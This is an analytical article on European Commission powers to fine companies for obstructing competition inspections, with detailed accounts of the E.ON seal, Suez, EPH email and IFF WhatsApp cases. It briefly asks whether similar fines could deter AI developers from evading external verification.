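# Fines for obstructing European Commission inspections, and whether they could deter evasion of AI verification

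## What may Commission inspectors demand, and what counts as obstruction?

The European Commission enforces the European Union's competition rules, which forbid cartels and the abuse of a dominant market position. Most evidence of a cartel is in the files of the companies that run it, so the Commission can send officials to a company's premises without warning to examine and copy its records. The law calls this an inspection, but lawyers and journalists usually call it a dawn raid. If the company obstructs the inspection, for instance by breaking a seal or deleting messages, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its turnover, even if nobody ever proves there was a cartel.

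Does a fine of that size outweigh what a company can gain by hiding evidence, and would it do so for a developer of artificial intelligence (AI)? AI verification means checks by outsiders that an AI developer or computing provider is complying with a law or agreement on what it trains or runs. A developer with something to hide would face roughly the same choice as a cartel member during an inspection, which is to let the inspectors look or to obstruct them and pay the fine.

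### From the decision to the departure

The Commission takes its powers from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003). It can order an inspection by a decision under Article 20(4). The decision must include the subject matter and purpose of the inspection, the starting date, the penalties for resisting, and the company's right to challenge the decision in court. Before adopting it, the Commission consults the competition authority of the member state where the premises are. Under Article 20(3), officials can also arrive with only a written authorisation, but the Commission cannot then fine a company for refusing them entry. If the company lets them in and then hands over incomplete records, the Commission can fine it.

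The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024) is the best guide to what happens during an inspection. The officials prove their identity and hand over a certified copy of the decision. Someone at the company signs for it, which confirms only that it was delivered. The company can call its outside lawyers, but the inspectors may enter, serve the decision and occupy the offices they choose before any lawyer arrives. They will accept only a short delay before examining the records. They do not have to justify the decision or elaborate on what they are looking for.

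If a company refuses entry, Article 20(6) requires the member state to help the Commission, which has no police of its own, by sending police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission for that, the judge checks that the Commission's inspection decision is authentic and that the planned force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask the Commission why it suspects the company, but may not question the need for the inspection or demand to see the Commission's file.

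Article 20(2) gives inspectors five powers. They may enter any premises, land or vehicle of the company; examine business records in any form; take copies; seal premises or records for as long as the inspection requires; and ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents connected with the subject of the inspection, and record the answers.

Inspections often continue past the first evening, so the inspectors lock the papers they have selected in a room or cabinet and put a tamper-evident sticker, called a seal, across the opening. They draw up a minute when they attach the seal and another, recording its condition, when they remove it. The company must make sure that nobody breaks the seal in the meantime.

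Inspectors can require the company to temporarily block individual users' email accounts, which stops those users from deleting messages during the inspection. Mondaq's *EU General Court upholds European Commission's dawn raid powers*, a law firm's note, describes how this worked at the Czech energy group EPH. The inspector asked the company to block the accounts of four people in key positions and set new passwords, so that only the inspectors had access during the inspection.

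The inspectors may then search servers, laptops, phones, backup tapes and cloud services, as well as private devices found on the premises that staff use for work. They may use the company's own search functions or bring forensic software, which makes an exact copy of the data, including any deleted files it can recover, and searches that copy. Company representatives may watch but not interfere.

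Inspectors can search cloud services, but their power to inspect still depends on their power to enter a building or a vehicle. The European Commission (2025) consulted on removing that condition, so that an inspection would cover all business records wherever the company stores them, and on a separate power to order a company to preserve information. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission intended to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among the member states no earlier than 2027. This dependence on physical entry may be the more important limit for AI verification, since a developer's training runs can take place in a data centre far from its offices.

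Before the inspectors leave, the company can review the data they have provisionally selected and object, for example, that a document is confidential legal advice or is unrelated to the subject of the inspection. The inspectors take two encrypted copies of the final selection, leave the company a copy, and wipe their own equipment. If they run out of time, they can take the unsearched data to Brussels in a sealed envelope and finish searching it there, with the company's representatives invited to attend. The company's duty to preserve evidence continues after the visit, for which the Commission cites the EU courts' *Qualcomm* judgments of 2019 and 2021.

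### What the Commission can punish

Article 23(1) covers obstruction in three of its points, (c) to (e). The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- under point (c), produces the required records in incomplete form during an inspection, or refuses to submit to an inspection ordered by decision;
- under point (d), gives an incorrect or misleading answer to an inspector's question, fails or refuses to give a complete answer on facts relating to the subject of the inspection, or fails to correct a staff member's wrong answer within the time the Commission sets;
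- under point (e), breaks a seal, or lets someone else break it.

The list does not mention deleting a chat message or reopening a blocked email account. The Commission has dealt with such conduct by reading point (c) broadly, so that a company can be fined for refusing to submit to an inspection even if it let the inspectors in. EPH let them in but failed to keep an email account blocked and diverted incoming messages. The Commission fined it €2.5 million for refusing to submit to the inspection, and the General Court (2014), the lower of the two EU courts that hear these cases, dismissed the company's challenge. The Commission concluded in *EC welcomes General Court judgment confirming its inspection powers* (2014) that tampering with electronically stored data is illegal and that it will punish it.

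How much more? In its explanatory note the European Commission asks for full and active cooperation, and the examples are quite demanding. The company may have to explain how its IT systems fit together, run particular commands on them, switch on the built-in functions that stop users deleting data, disconnect computers from the network, take out drives and put them back, and give the inspectors support with administrator rights. If the inspectors ask, it must also supply log files showing how its staff carried out these requests. On this reading a company can obstruct an inspection by sitting still. (The note is for information only and does not bind anyone as an interpretation of the law. Article 20(4) itself requires companies only to "submit", so the exact reach of the duty depends on what the courts will accept.)

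Article 21 lets the Commission inspect other places, including the homes of directors and staff, if it reasonably suspects that records relevant to a serious infringement are kept there and a national judge agrees beforehand. But points (c) to (e) of Article 23(1) all refer to inspections and powers under Article 20, so on the wording alone the Commission cannot impose an obstruction fine when a director refuses to let inspectors into their home, and has to rely on the police instead.

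#### Negligence, and who pays

Negligence is enough for every form of obstruction on the list. The Commission warns in its note that deleting business records through negligence may count as obstruction. If the Commission had to prove intent, a company could blame a careless assistant or an automatic clean-up routine, and the messages that might prove otherwise could be among those deleted. In *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012), a case about a broken seal, the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded the General Court's view that negligence is not a mitigating circumstance when setting the fine.

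The Commission fines the undertaking, the economic unit that EU competition law holds liable, which can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. If an employee deletes a chat on their own initiative, the undertaking is liable, and Article 23 contains no fine for the employee. The Commission therefore leaves it to the undertaking to warn its staff as soon as the inspection begins. The undertaking can also be responsible for people it does not employ. In the E.ON case, the General Court considered that the company should have told its cleaning contractor what the seal meant and made sure that the cleaner did not break it.

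The rules are more lenient about spoken answers than about broken seals, for which a company gets no second chance. If an inspector questions an employee whom the company had not authorised to speak for it, the Commission must give the company time to correct or complete the answer. If the company does so in time, it is not fined for the employee's mistake.

### Three sanctions and their ceilings

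The obstruction fine is one of three financial sanctions in Regulation 1/2003, all of which depend on turnover. Total turnover means all of the undertaking's sales in the preceding business year, not just those in the market under suspicion.

Article 23(1) caps the fine for obstruction at 1% of total turnover, here €100 million. The cap in Article 23(2) for a substantive infringement, the cartel or abuse that the inspectors came to look for, is 10%, or €1 billion. The fines are separate, and the Commission does not have to prove a substantive infringement to fine a company for obstruction.

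The third sanction, the periodic penalty payment in Article 24, accumulates daily until the company complies, at up to 5% of average daily turnover. The invented firm takes in about €27.4 million a day (€10 billion divided by 365), so the Commission could charge it up to €1.37 million for each day it refused to submit to an inspection. At that rate, the payments would reach the maximum obstruction fine after 73 days and the maximum cartel fine after 730. These periods are the same for a firm of any size, because the payments and both maximum fines are proportional to turnover.

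A daily penalty is useful only while the company can still comply, for example by opening a locked office. It can't restore a shredded file, and Article 24 accordingly has no periodic payment for a broken seal. Once the company complies, the Commission may also set the final amount below the sum that has built up. Of the two procedural sanctions, only the one-off fine remains for evidence that is already gone.

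All these figures are maximums. The Commission sets each fine considering the gravity and duration of the offence, and the amount can be far below the maximum. E.ON's €38 million fine for a broken seal was about 0.14% of its turnover.

Even so, the change from the earlier law was enormous. Until 1 May 2004, the date given in the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*, inspections came under the Council of the European Economic Community's *Regulation No 17* (1962). Its fines for obstruction ran from 100 to 5,000 units of account. (The unit of account was the currency of the Community budget, and it later became the ecu and then the euro, one for one.)

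| Sanction | Ceiling under Regulation 17 | Ceiling under Regulation 1/2003 | Ceiling today for a firm with €10 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction fine | 5,000 units of account | 1% of total turnover | €100 million |
| Periodic penalty payment | 1,000 units of account a day | 5% of average daily turnover, per day | €1.37 million a day |
| Fine for a substantive infringement | 1 million units of account, or 10% of turnover if higher | 10% of total turnover | €1 billion |

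The bottom row hardly changed because the Council had already tied cartel fines to the size of the firm in 1962. But it set the fine for obstruction at a flat sum that was trivial for any large company. Under those rules, the hypothetical firm would have risked up to €1 billion for running a cartel and about €5,000 for refusing an inspection. The new ceiling for obstruction is 20,000 times as high as the old one.

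The range of offences also grew, as points (d) and (e) of Article 23(1) added fines for false answers and broken seals. Regulation 17 had punished only incomplete records and refusals to submit to an inspection. It let inspectors ask for explanations on the spot but set no fine for a false answer, and it gave them no power to seal anything.

The ceiling on fines for obstruction is 1% of turnover, a tenth of the 10% ceiling for the underlying infringement. In the E.ON case, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that a company might escape the larger fine by breaking a seal and removing the evidence, so the obstruction fine has to be large enough to dissuade it. Whether a 1% ceiling allows a fine that large depends on how likely the hidden evidence was to lead to a fine for the infringement, and the regulation contains no formula for that.

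### From charges to court

Before the Commission can fine a company for obstruction, it must send the company a statement of objections, which is its formal list of charges. The company gets access to the Commission's file, apart from internal documents and other firms' secrets, and can answer in writing and at an oral hearing. The Commission may base its decision only on objections the company has had the chance to answer. It must also consult a committee of the national competition authorities and take "the utmost account" of the committee's opinion, though the opinion is not binding. The Commission then adopts the decision and publishes the main points, including the company's name and the penalty.

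Up to this stage, the Commission has inspected, charged and fined the company. Judges become involved only if the company challenges the fine before the General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase it under Article 31. The Commission has to prove the obstruction, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. The General Court's ruling can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law. Even if that court would have set a different amount, it intervenes on the amount only if the fine is so excessive as to be disproportionate.

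The Commission has three years to act on obstruction, compared with five for a cartel. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the clock, up to a limit of six years, excluding time in court. In E.ON's case, inspectors found the damaged seal on 30 May 2006, and the Commission sent its charges that October. It imposed the fine on 30 January 2008, after 20 months of argument, largely about the seal's adhesive. The Court of Justice dismissed the company's last appeal on 22 November 2012.

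## How did broken seals cost E.ON €38 million and Suez €8 million?

The seal in the E.ON case was a plastic sticker about the size of a playing card. It looked different in the morning from how it had looked the night before, and E.ON and the Commission argued about the reason for more than six years. The Commission had never before fined anyone for a broken seal, so the courts had to decide what a damaged seal proves and against whom. Four years after the E.ON inspection, the French water and waste group Suez Environnement faced the same charge and admitted it.

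### One night in Munich

In May 2006 the Commission sent inspectors to energy companies that it suspected of anti-competitive agreements. On the afternoon of 29 May, ten inspectors arrived at the Munich offices of E.ON Energie AG ("E.ON" from here on), a subsidiary of the German energy group E.ON. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, four came from the Commission and six from the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority. E.ON said it had no objection to the inspection.

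By evening the inspectors had selected documents but had not yet registered or copied them all. The Commission has no power to remove original documents, and its inspectors must keep to office hours unless the company lets them stay longer, according to Commission questions and answers reprinted as EUbusiness' *Commission fine on E.ON for breach of seal during inspection* (2008). The documents therefore stayed overnight in room G.505, in the company's own building.

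The team leader locked the door and stuck the seal across the door and its frame, with about two thirds of it on the door. A notice printed on the seal warned that the Commission could impose a fine for breaking it. Representatives of the Commission, the Bundeskartellamt and E.ON signed a record of the sealing, and the inspectors left with the key. E.ON at first said this was the only key. In reply to a later request for information, it disclosed that 20 master keys also opened the door.

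The seal is a film that is almost impossible to tear, held to the door by a white adhesive. When someone peels it off, some of the adhesive stays on the door, forming the word "VOID" in letters about 5 mm high, repeated over the whole area of the sticker. The film turns transparent in the same places, so the word also appears in the film, and pressing the film back into place does not remove it.

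The inspectors returned at about 8.45 the next morning. The seal was untorn and still stretched from door to frame, but according to their report "VOID" was clearly visible across its whole surface. The seal had also moved about 2 mm upwards and sideways, leaving traces of adhesive along its lower and right-hand edges. Half an hour later the team leader opened the door, which pulled part of the seal loose and exposed the back. The back had white traces next to the transparent letters, in places where the Commission said there had been no glue before.

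One would expect these marks if somebody had peeled the seal off and stuck it back slightly out of position. The white letters on the door would no longer line up with the clear letters in the film, and some of the white would stick to the film beside the clear letters. The marks can't show who removed the seal, when, or whether that person then opened the door.

E.ON refused to sign the inspectors' report. The next day it added a statement saying that nobody had noticed any change in the documents when the door was opened, and that the "VOID" lettering on the door frame was completely intact when the seal came off that evening. The first point was weak, because nobody could tell whether a document was missing without a full list. The second became one of E.ON's better arguments.

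### Cleaning fluid, vibration and old glue

E.ON first blamed the cleaner, then vibration, humidity, the age of the seal and the way the inspectors had applied it. During 2007 it sent the Commission three reports by a scientific institute. The Commission questioned 3M, the manufacturer of the seal, and hired an adhesives expert. According to the text in EUbusiness, both confirmed that the only explanation they could conceive of was that somebody had taken the seal off the door and put it back.

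According to *Breaching the seal*, a summary of the decision by the law firm Fieldfisher, E.ON suggested that the cleaner had displaced the seal by wiping it with a damp cloth. The seal would still have been broken, probably through negligence, since E.ON was responsible for warning its cleaners. E.ON had a better defence if the cleaning fluid, Synto, had made the letters appear by itself, because then the seal had not been broken. The Commission obtained the same fluid from the cleaning company and tested it. The General Court, which heard E.ON's first challenge, held that E.ON had not proved that Synto could cause a false alarm.

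E.ON also blamed vibrations from the room next door, which Crowell & Moring's *Fine of € 38 million (US$ 51 million) for Procedural Breach* identifies as a conference room. The Commission accepted that a shaking door might loosen a millimetre or two of the seal along the gap, but that would not make letters appear across the whole surface or leave glue in new places on the back. The General Court found no proof that the damp air in Munich that night had altered the seal, alone or combined with the vibrations.

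E.ON said that the seal was past its shelf life, since 3M had made it in December 2002, nearly three and a half years before the inspection. The Commission replied that its seals had no expiry date, only a product guarantee that might have run out, and that many seals from the same batch had worked properly when tested. The courts did not need to decide whether the seal had expired, because E.ON had no evidence that age could make "VOID" appear on a seal that nobody had touched. Other seals from the same batch were in the same building that night and did not show the word.

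E.ON reasonably replied to that last point that mass production can yield a single faulty item in a good batch. It added that the other seals had been on three filing cabinets, while the disputed seal was on a soundproof door with an aluminium frame. The Court of Justice of the European Union declined to reconsider the finding about the batch because it reviews only points of law. As for the door, the court noted that E.ON had not challenged a finding that this type of seal suited practically all surfaces. That finding was based on the manufacturer's information and the expert's tests.

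E.ON's complaints about poor adhesion were its weakest, because poor adhesion can hide a real breach but does not explain letters across the whole seal. E.ON said that the inspectors had not cleaned the door properly, that the technical bulletin for the seal did not mention anodised aluminium, and that the inspectors had not peeled off the backing as instructed. The General Court rejected the complaint about the backing as unfounded. As for the other two, a seal that sticks badly to a dirty or unsuitable surface may come away without leaving the letters, because the adhesive has not gripped. The manufacturer's advice to use additional security where tampering could be costly did not help E.ON either. E.ON took it as a sign that the label was unsuitable for official sealing, but the General Court took it as a warning that the label might fail to react.

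E.ON also argued that removing the seal and pressing it back down would have damaged the white letters underneath. The letters on the door frame were intact, so E.ON concluded that "VOID" had appeared there without anyone lifting that part of the seal, and could have appeared on the door in the same way. The General Court dismissed the condition of those letters as irrelevant. The Court of Justice treated the dispute as one of fact and added that the rest of the evidence was enough to support the finding.

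This answer is the least satisfying, because neither court seems to have explained how the letters on the frame survived. But E.ON's theory does not explain why the whole seal had moved 2 mm or how glue got onto the back of it. On balance, the physical evidence favours the Commission quite heavily, because E.ON had to explain all three marks and most of its suggestions explained one at most.

E.ON's laboratory tests did not supply the missing evidence. The General Court criticised the institute for its small samples and for the amount of cleaning fluid it had used. E.ON had also refused to use original seals in the tests or to let a Commission official attend them. The Commission, for its part, had led its expert by asking them to "confirm" that the factors E.ON cited could not have produced a false alarm. The court accepted the answers because the expert had reworded the questions in an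 open form before replying.

### Who had to prove what

E.ON's main legal complaint was that the General Court had reversed the burden of proof. The Commission bears that burden, yet E.ON had lost because it could not prove that the seal had malfunctioned.

Whether a plausible alternative explanation is enough depends on the Commission's evidence. If the Commission infers collusion only because several firms behaved alike and nothing else would explain it, a company can defeat that inference with another plausible explanation. But if the Commission can show that the firms attended a plainly anti-competitive meeting, the company has to prove that the circumstance it relies on existed and that it undermines the Commission's evidence.

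The courts applied the same rule to the seal as to the meeting. The record of the sealing, the report from the next morning and the inspectors' statements were together enough, in principle, to establish a breach. E.ON then had to produce evidence against them. It objected that a mark on a sticker is more ambiguous than a document, especially if the sticker is past its shelf life, but the Court of Justice held that the General Court had made no error in applying the rule.

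There is an exception for a company that cannot obtain the proof it needs because of something the Commission did, and E.ON tried to rely on it. The Commission had chosen an old seal and had opened the door, which disturbed the seal, before securing the evidence. The photographs in the case were taken that afternoon with a mobile phone. The General Court rejected E.ON's argument because eight inspectors who were present had confirmed the altered state of the seal. Still, a photograph at 8.45 would have been easy to take and would have avoided much of the argument about how visible the letters were.

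The Court of Justice also reasoned that if a company could discredit a seal merely by saying it might have been defective, the Commission could no longer use seals at all. That is true, and it shows why the Commission needs the rule, but it does not show that false alarms are rare. The evidence for that was the tests, the manufacturer's statements and the fact that the other seals had worked properly. The General Court saw no need to rule on whether false alarms were possible in general. A company that could produce a false alarm under realistic conditions, on an original seal with the Commission's officials watching, would have a much better case than E.ON had.

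### Why an empty room would have made no difference

In January 2008, about two weeks before the Commission's decision, E.ON submitted sworn statements from 20 people who it said held keys to room G.505 that evening. Each declared that they had either not been in that part of the building overnight or not opened the door. If all of them were telling the truth and nobody had borrowed a key, nobody had touched the documents.

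The courts held that this did not matter. The offence is breaking the seal, and someone can peel off a sticker without using a key or entering the room. The Court of Justice explained that the rule protects inspections from the doubt a broken seal creates. Once the seal is broken, nobody can be sure the evidence behind it is complete, even if every page is still there.

If the Commission instead had to prove that a document was missing, it would need a list of the documents in the room, but it uses seals because it has not had time to make one. To prove that someone had opened the door, it would need a witness, and an inspector on guard all night would make the seal redundant. A company would have the best chance of escaping a fine if it removed the papers before anyone had listed them, which is the kind of concealment the rule is meant to prevent.

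The Commission found that E.ON had broken the seal "at least negligently", but left open whether anyone had done so on purpose or taken anything away. It fined E.ON €38 million for the broken seal alone. DW's *Price-Fixing Scandal* (2008) reported that the Commission wanted to send a "clear message".

### Through two courts

E.ON asked the General Court to annul the decision or reduce the fine. On 15 December 2010 the court rejected all nine of E.ON's arguments. Most concerned the seal and the burden of proof, and one concerned the size of the fine.

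E.ON appealed to the Court of Justice in February 2011. Before the court rules, an Advocate General, who is an independent member of the court, may give the judges a non-binding opinion. In *Opinion of Advocate General Bot delivered on 21 June 2012*, Bot (2012) advised them to reject every ground of appeal about the evidence. He considered it obvious that E.ON had to show that the seal's expired shelf life had caused the letters to appear. He agreed with E.ON on one point, that the General Court had not examined the amount of the fine thoroughly enough, and proposed sending that question back to the General Court.

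The Commission objected to this last part and asked for the hearing to be reopened. The Court of Justice refused the request, but it also disagreed with Bot. In November 2012 the Court dismissed the whole appeal, including the complaint that the fine was disproportionate, and ordered E.ON to pay the costs.

### Can a company be guilty if nobody knows who did it?

E.ON's best objection, which does not depend on the glue, is that the Commission never identified the person who touched the seal. It also had no evidence that anyone had opened the door, and no document was known to be missing. All 20 keyholders had sworn that they were innocent, and the General Court declined to hear them in person. Bot himself describes these fines as penal in nature. A court would be unlikely to convict an individual of tampering with evidence on the basis of a seal alone, if nobody knew whether that person had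 been near it.

The Commission accused the company, not a person, and negligence was enough for a fine. E.ON controlled the building and said no unauthorised person was inside that night, so if somebody removed the seal, it was somebody E.ON had let in. The keyholders' statements couldn't rule out everyone else in the building, because removing a sticker doesn't require a key. E.ON had to take "all necessary measures to prevent any tampering with the seal", according to a General Court statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

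E.ON had fallen short of that in at least one way, because it had a security service at its disposal but had not told everyone in the building to respect the seal. The finding of negligence therefore had some factual basis. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2011) advised other companies to tell everyone with access to the area about the seal and the consequences of breaking it.

The reply seems sound on the question of who broke the seal. If the Commission had to name the culprit, a company could defeat the charge by having every employee deny it, and the more people had keys, the safer the company would be from a fine. The company is also much better placed than the Commission to prevent a breach or find out who was responsible. It can put a guard by the door and photograph the seal at night and again in the morning.

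The E.ON judgments don't settle what would happen to a company that had taken all these precautions and still found "VOID" on the seal, because E.ON had not taken them. The regulation requires at least negligence, so in principle such a company should escape a fine. Its guard and photographs could also show that the letters had appeared without anybody touching the seal, which is the sort of evidence E.ON lacked. But if the courts inferred negligence from the broken seal alone, the precautions would not help, and the company would in effect be strictly liable.

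The Commission may also have punished an innocent company. The evidence that the seal had been removed was strong, but it came largely from the Commission's own inspectors, their German colleagues and the firm that made the seal. The courts' approach leaves a company in E.ON's position with the risk of a rare malfunction that it cannot reproduce. If the Commission bore that risk instead, companies could remove evidence overnight and blame a faulty seal. The courts' choice is easier to defend because companies hold the keys to their own premises, but it would be easier still if the Commission photographed its seals before touching them.

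### Suez admits it

The second case took place in Paris. The Commission inspected French water companies from 13 to 16 April 2010, including Lyonnaise des Eaux, a subsidiary of Suez Environnement, according to Agence Europe's *Suez Environment and LDE are fined for breach of a seal* (2011). The inspectors sealed an office at Lyonnaise des Eaux's headquarters and found the seal broken when they returned on the second morning.

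The Commission opened formal proceedings about seven weeks later, on 4 June. Suez first reacted publicly by calling the breach "unfortunate" (Agence Europe, 2010). The two companies later admitted that an employee of Lyonnaise des Eaux had broken the seal. The company described this as "inadvertent", according to EUbusiness' *EU fines Suez Environnement over antitrust probe* (2011).

On 24 May 2011 the Commission fined Suez and Lyonnaise des Eaux €8 million. Courthouse News reported that the Commission had considered the company's cooperation when setting the amount. The claim that the breach was inadvertent was no defence, since negligence is enough to establish the infringement.

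The admission saved the Commission a lot of work. The Commission took 13 months to get from the broken seal to the fine, compared with 20 in E.ON's case, and it did not have to prove the breach against a company that disputed it. E.ON disputed the breach and got no reduction. It argued that its expert reports and its questioning of the keyholders should count in its favour, but the General Court said that E.ON had done these things to defend itself and that they had not helped the Commission's investigation.

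The size of the company also affects the fine, so the gap between €38 million and €8 million doesn't show how much E.ON lost by fighting. The Commission had also told E.ON that its fine was lower than it might have been because the case was the first of its kind. E.ON's appeal had some chance of success, at least on the amount, since it had persuaded the Advocate General. Still, a company has little to gain by denying that the seal is broken if the marks are there and it has no evidence that the seal was faulty.

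Suez's admission of a careless breach established who had broken the seal, which the Commission never learned in Munich, but it did not establish what happened inside the office. A company whose employee had gone in to remove a file would have had every reason to call the breach an accident too. If the Commission had no complete list of what was in the office, it would have had trouble telling the two cases apart.

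## How have diverted email, deleted messages and withheld IT information been punished?

Five months before the Paris inspection, Commission inspectors in Prague used passwords instead of stickers to protect evidence, and the companies under inspection undid that protection twice in three days. The resulting fine was the Commission's first for obstructing a search of IT systems (Citron, 2012, *Crackdown on IT Obstruction of Dawn Raids*). Since then, the Commission has fined one company for deleted WhatsApp messages and charged another with withholding basic information about its organisation and IT systems.

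### A locked-out employee calls the help desk

On the morning of 24 November 2009, seven representatives of the Commission and four of the Czech competition authority arrived at an office building in Prague to inspect the energy group EPH and its subsidiary EP Investment Advisors (EPIA). The General Court's judgment describes what followed almost hour by hour. The inspectors handed the inspection decision and the explanatory note to EPIA's executive director, who also sat on EPH's board ("the director" from here on). The companies said they had no objection.

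An inspector asked the director to describe how the companies were organised and to call whoever ran their IT. He was also told that IT would have to block the email accounts of four people in key positions, including his own. EPH and EPIA had changed hands a few weeks earlier and did not yet have an IT department. A bank in their former parent's group still provided their IT services from the third floor, where all the IT staff worked in one room.

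At about 11.30 the Commission's IT specialist told the head of IT to block the four accounts until further notice. An hour later, one of the staff gave the accounts new passwords that only the inspectors knew. The accounts would still receive new email for the inspectors to read.

At about 14.00 one of the four, a public relations expert who acted as the companies' spokesman, was working from home and couldn't get into his email. He phoned the IT department, and the employee who took the call reset his password. The inspectors found out the next day, when their specialist tried to open the account and could not. The log file showed continuous access to the account from 14.50 on the first day until 13.05 on the second, a little over 22 hours.

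By then the director had himself asked the head of IT, at about noon on the second day, to stop new messages from reaching the four inboxes. The companies' mail passed through a server of the former parent before it reached individual accounts, so the IT department could hold messages back there, but it did so only for the director's account. At noon on the third and last day, the inspectors noticed that his inbox contained nothing new, and the head of IT then explained what he had done.

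In March 2012 the Commission fined the companies €2.5 million for letting the spokesman back into an email account that inspectors had ordered blocked, and for keeping new mail out of the director's account, which the inspectors were supposed to see in full. It found that the companies had reopened the spokesman's account through negligence and diverted the director's mail on purpose.

### Did the inspectors have to lose anything?

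EPH and EPIA accepted most of the facts. They did not challenge the log file or, in court, the minutes of the incidents, which the head of IT had signed. Their best argument was that nobody had shown that the inspectors lost any emails. They said that the system automatically copied messages to the server, where the inspectors could have looked for them, and that the spokesman could not have altered the files on his computer's hard drive because he had connected remotely. They added that the Commission should have checked when the server last made a backup, and that it had recovered deleted files itself in an earlier case.

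The General Court held that none of this mattered. The inspectors had asked for exclusive access to the spokesman's account, and failing to give it to them was in itself a refusal to submit to the inspection. The Commission had to prove that someone had been able to use the blocked account, but not that this person had changed or deleted anything. The court drew on its E.ON judgment, in which it had treated the broken seal as an offence whether or not anyone had entered the room. It added that inspectors should be able to find evidence where a company normally keeps it, and do not have to search the rest of its IT systems for a surviving copy.

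The companies also said that the diversion was short and could have affected only a few unimportant emails, since the investigation went back to 2006. The court replied that the number and importance of the emails did not affect whether there was an offence. It was enough that the inspection decision covered them, which the companies did not deny. It also did not matter that the Commission had brought no case against the companies for a substantive infringement.

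This strictness is hard to avoid for the spokesman's account. Someone with 22 hours in a mailbox can delete a message in seconds, and unless the inspectors copied the mailbox first, they have nothing to compare it with. The companies had a stronger argument about the diverted mail, because holding a message on a server does not destroy it. Once the inspectors knew about the diversion, they could have compared the server with the inbox.

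But the inspectors first had to know that mail was being diverted. The head of IT explained the diversion only after they had noticed that messages were missing, on the last day of the visit. If they had not noticed, they would have left Prague without the messages. If the companies' argument were accepted, a firm could divert all its mail during an inspection and would have to say where it was only if the inspectors caught it.

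The Commission's inspection report also casts doubt on the companies' claim that everything was still available to the inspectors on the server. According to the report, the inspectors tried to restore certain electronic files, but the result was "strange" and many documents were still missing. This does not prove that anybody deleted them, and the court mentioned the episode only for the sake of completeness.

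### Who should have warned the IT staff?

The Commission based its finding of negligence on the head of IT's failure to pass on to his staff the instruction he had received from an inspector. It did not blame the spokesman for getting back into his account, or the employee who reset the password.

EPH and EPIA replied that he was not their employee. The court said it was enough that he was authorised to act for them, and the director had introduced him to the inspectors as the person in charge of their IT. The companies also argued that the inspectors should have told the four account holders about the block and warned everyone involved that disobedience could lead to a fine. The court disagreed, because an inspection has to be quick. The inspectors had given the decision, which mentions the possible fines, to someone authorised to receive it. From then on, the companies had to cooperate,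 whether or not a particular employee had heard of the inspection, and were responsible for telling their staff.

The companies' most perceptive argument compared the blocked account with a seal. A seal on a door is visible and unusual, they argued, but a blocked account looks ordinary, so inspectors should have to explain more when they block one. The court replied in two sentences that the inspectors' instructions were unequivocal and the companies had to carry them out.

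The comparison between a seal and a blocked account deserved a fuller answer. A seal carries a printed notice that can warn people who haven't been told about it, but to a help desk a blocked account looks just like a forgotten password. It is therefore more important to tell the help desk about the block, and the head of IT is best placed to do so. In Prague he could have done it in a minute, because his staff all sat in one room. One of them had changed the passwords there in his presence, about an hour and a half before the spokesman phoned. The companies claimed that there had been no time to instruct the staff, but they offered no evidence, and their letter to the Commission four days after the inspection had not mentioned the problem.

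The negligence finding is easier to accept than the one against E.ON, where nobody ever learned who had touched the seal. In Prague one identifiable person received a clear instruction and failed to pass it on, and the result was easy to predict because people who can't open their email call the help desk. The ruling would be harsher on a multinational whose help desk is on another continent, or whose staff can reset their own passwords online. Under the court's reasoning, such a company would have to find and close every route back into the account.

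#### What made the diversion intentional

The Commission found that the director and the head of IT had acted intentionally. Inspectors had told both directly that the accounts had to stay under the inspectors' exclusive control, and had made no exception for new mail. The Commission concluded that both must have known the diversion broke that instruction. The companies called this a mere assumption.

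The court thought the undisputed facts were enough. It rejected as unsubstantiated the claim that the director had told the inspectors what he was going to do. It also gave no weight to his claim that he had understood he was not to tell anyone about the inspection. The court found that the companies had offered no plausible alternative explanation for what had happened, though one can imagine an innocent motive, such as a belief that a frozen account should stop receiving mail. The Commission did not have to show that the director expected an incriminating message or that one arrived.

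What the spokesman knew was less clear. The day before the inspection, a Czech news site with links to EPH reported that inspections were looming and quoted him. He emailed the article to the director and others that evening. The companies complained that the Commission had shown prejudice against them by mentioning this in its charges. The court found no sign of prejudice, since the final decision did not accuse them of having been warned, and it treated the reopening of the account as negligent. The log file recorded when someone was in the account, but it could not have shown whether the spokesman knew about the inspectors.

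### A senior employee's phone

The next fine for digital obstruction came more than a decade later. From 7 to 10 March 2023, the Commission inspected the French subsidiary of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), which it suspected of taking part in a cartel in consumer fragrances and their ingredients. It also inspected other companies in the industry that month, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages*.

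The inspectors asked to see several employees' mobile phones, including that of a senior employee of both the subsidiary and its parent company. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024), he had learned that he was a target of the inspection and deleted WhatsApp messages he had exchanged with a competitor. IFF then gave the inspectors the phone without mentioning the deletion.

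The inspectors examined the phone and found that data had disappeared from it after IFF received the inspection decision. Their team included forensic IT experts with tools for detecting deleted or altered data, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024). IFF admitted the deletion on the spot and helped restore the messages the same day.

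The European Commission described the recovery of the deleted data in two ways. It wrote in the questions and answers that the team could recover the data, but in the summary of its decision that the inspectors had restored "most or possibly all" of the deleted data relevant to the investigation. The second description is more cautious and probably more reliable, because recovering some messages does not necessarily show whether others are still missing.

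The Commission had fined EPH under point (c) for refusing to submit to the inspection, but it fined IFF under the same point for producing records in incomplete form. In the Commission's view, IFF committed the offence when it handed over a phone with messages missing, and recovering them later could not undo that. As in Prague, the offence did not require any evidence to be permanently lost. That rule is easier to defend here because the employee chose which messages to delete. Without forensic tools, the inspectors might have missed only the messages he least wanted them to read.

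#### One man's decision, the company's intent

The Commission classed the offence as intentional because the employee deleted the messages on purpose. Its published reasoning does not depend on whether anyone else at IFF knew. A company might well resent this, particularly if it had told staff not to delete anything. An employee who chatted with a competitor may be protecting his own career as much as his employer.

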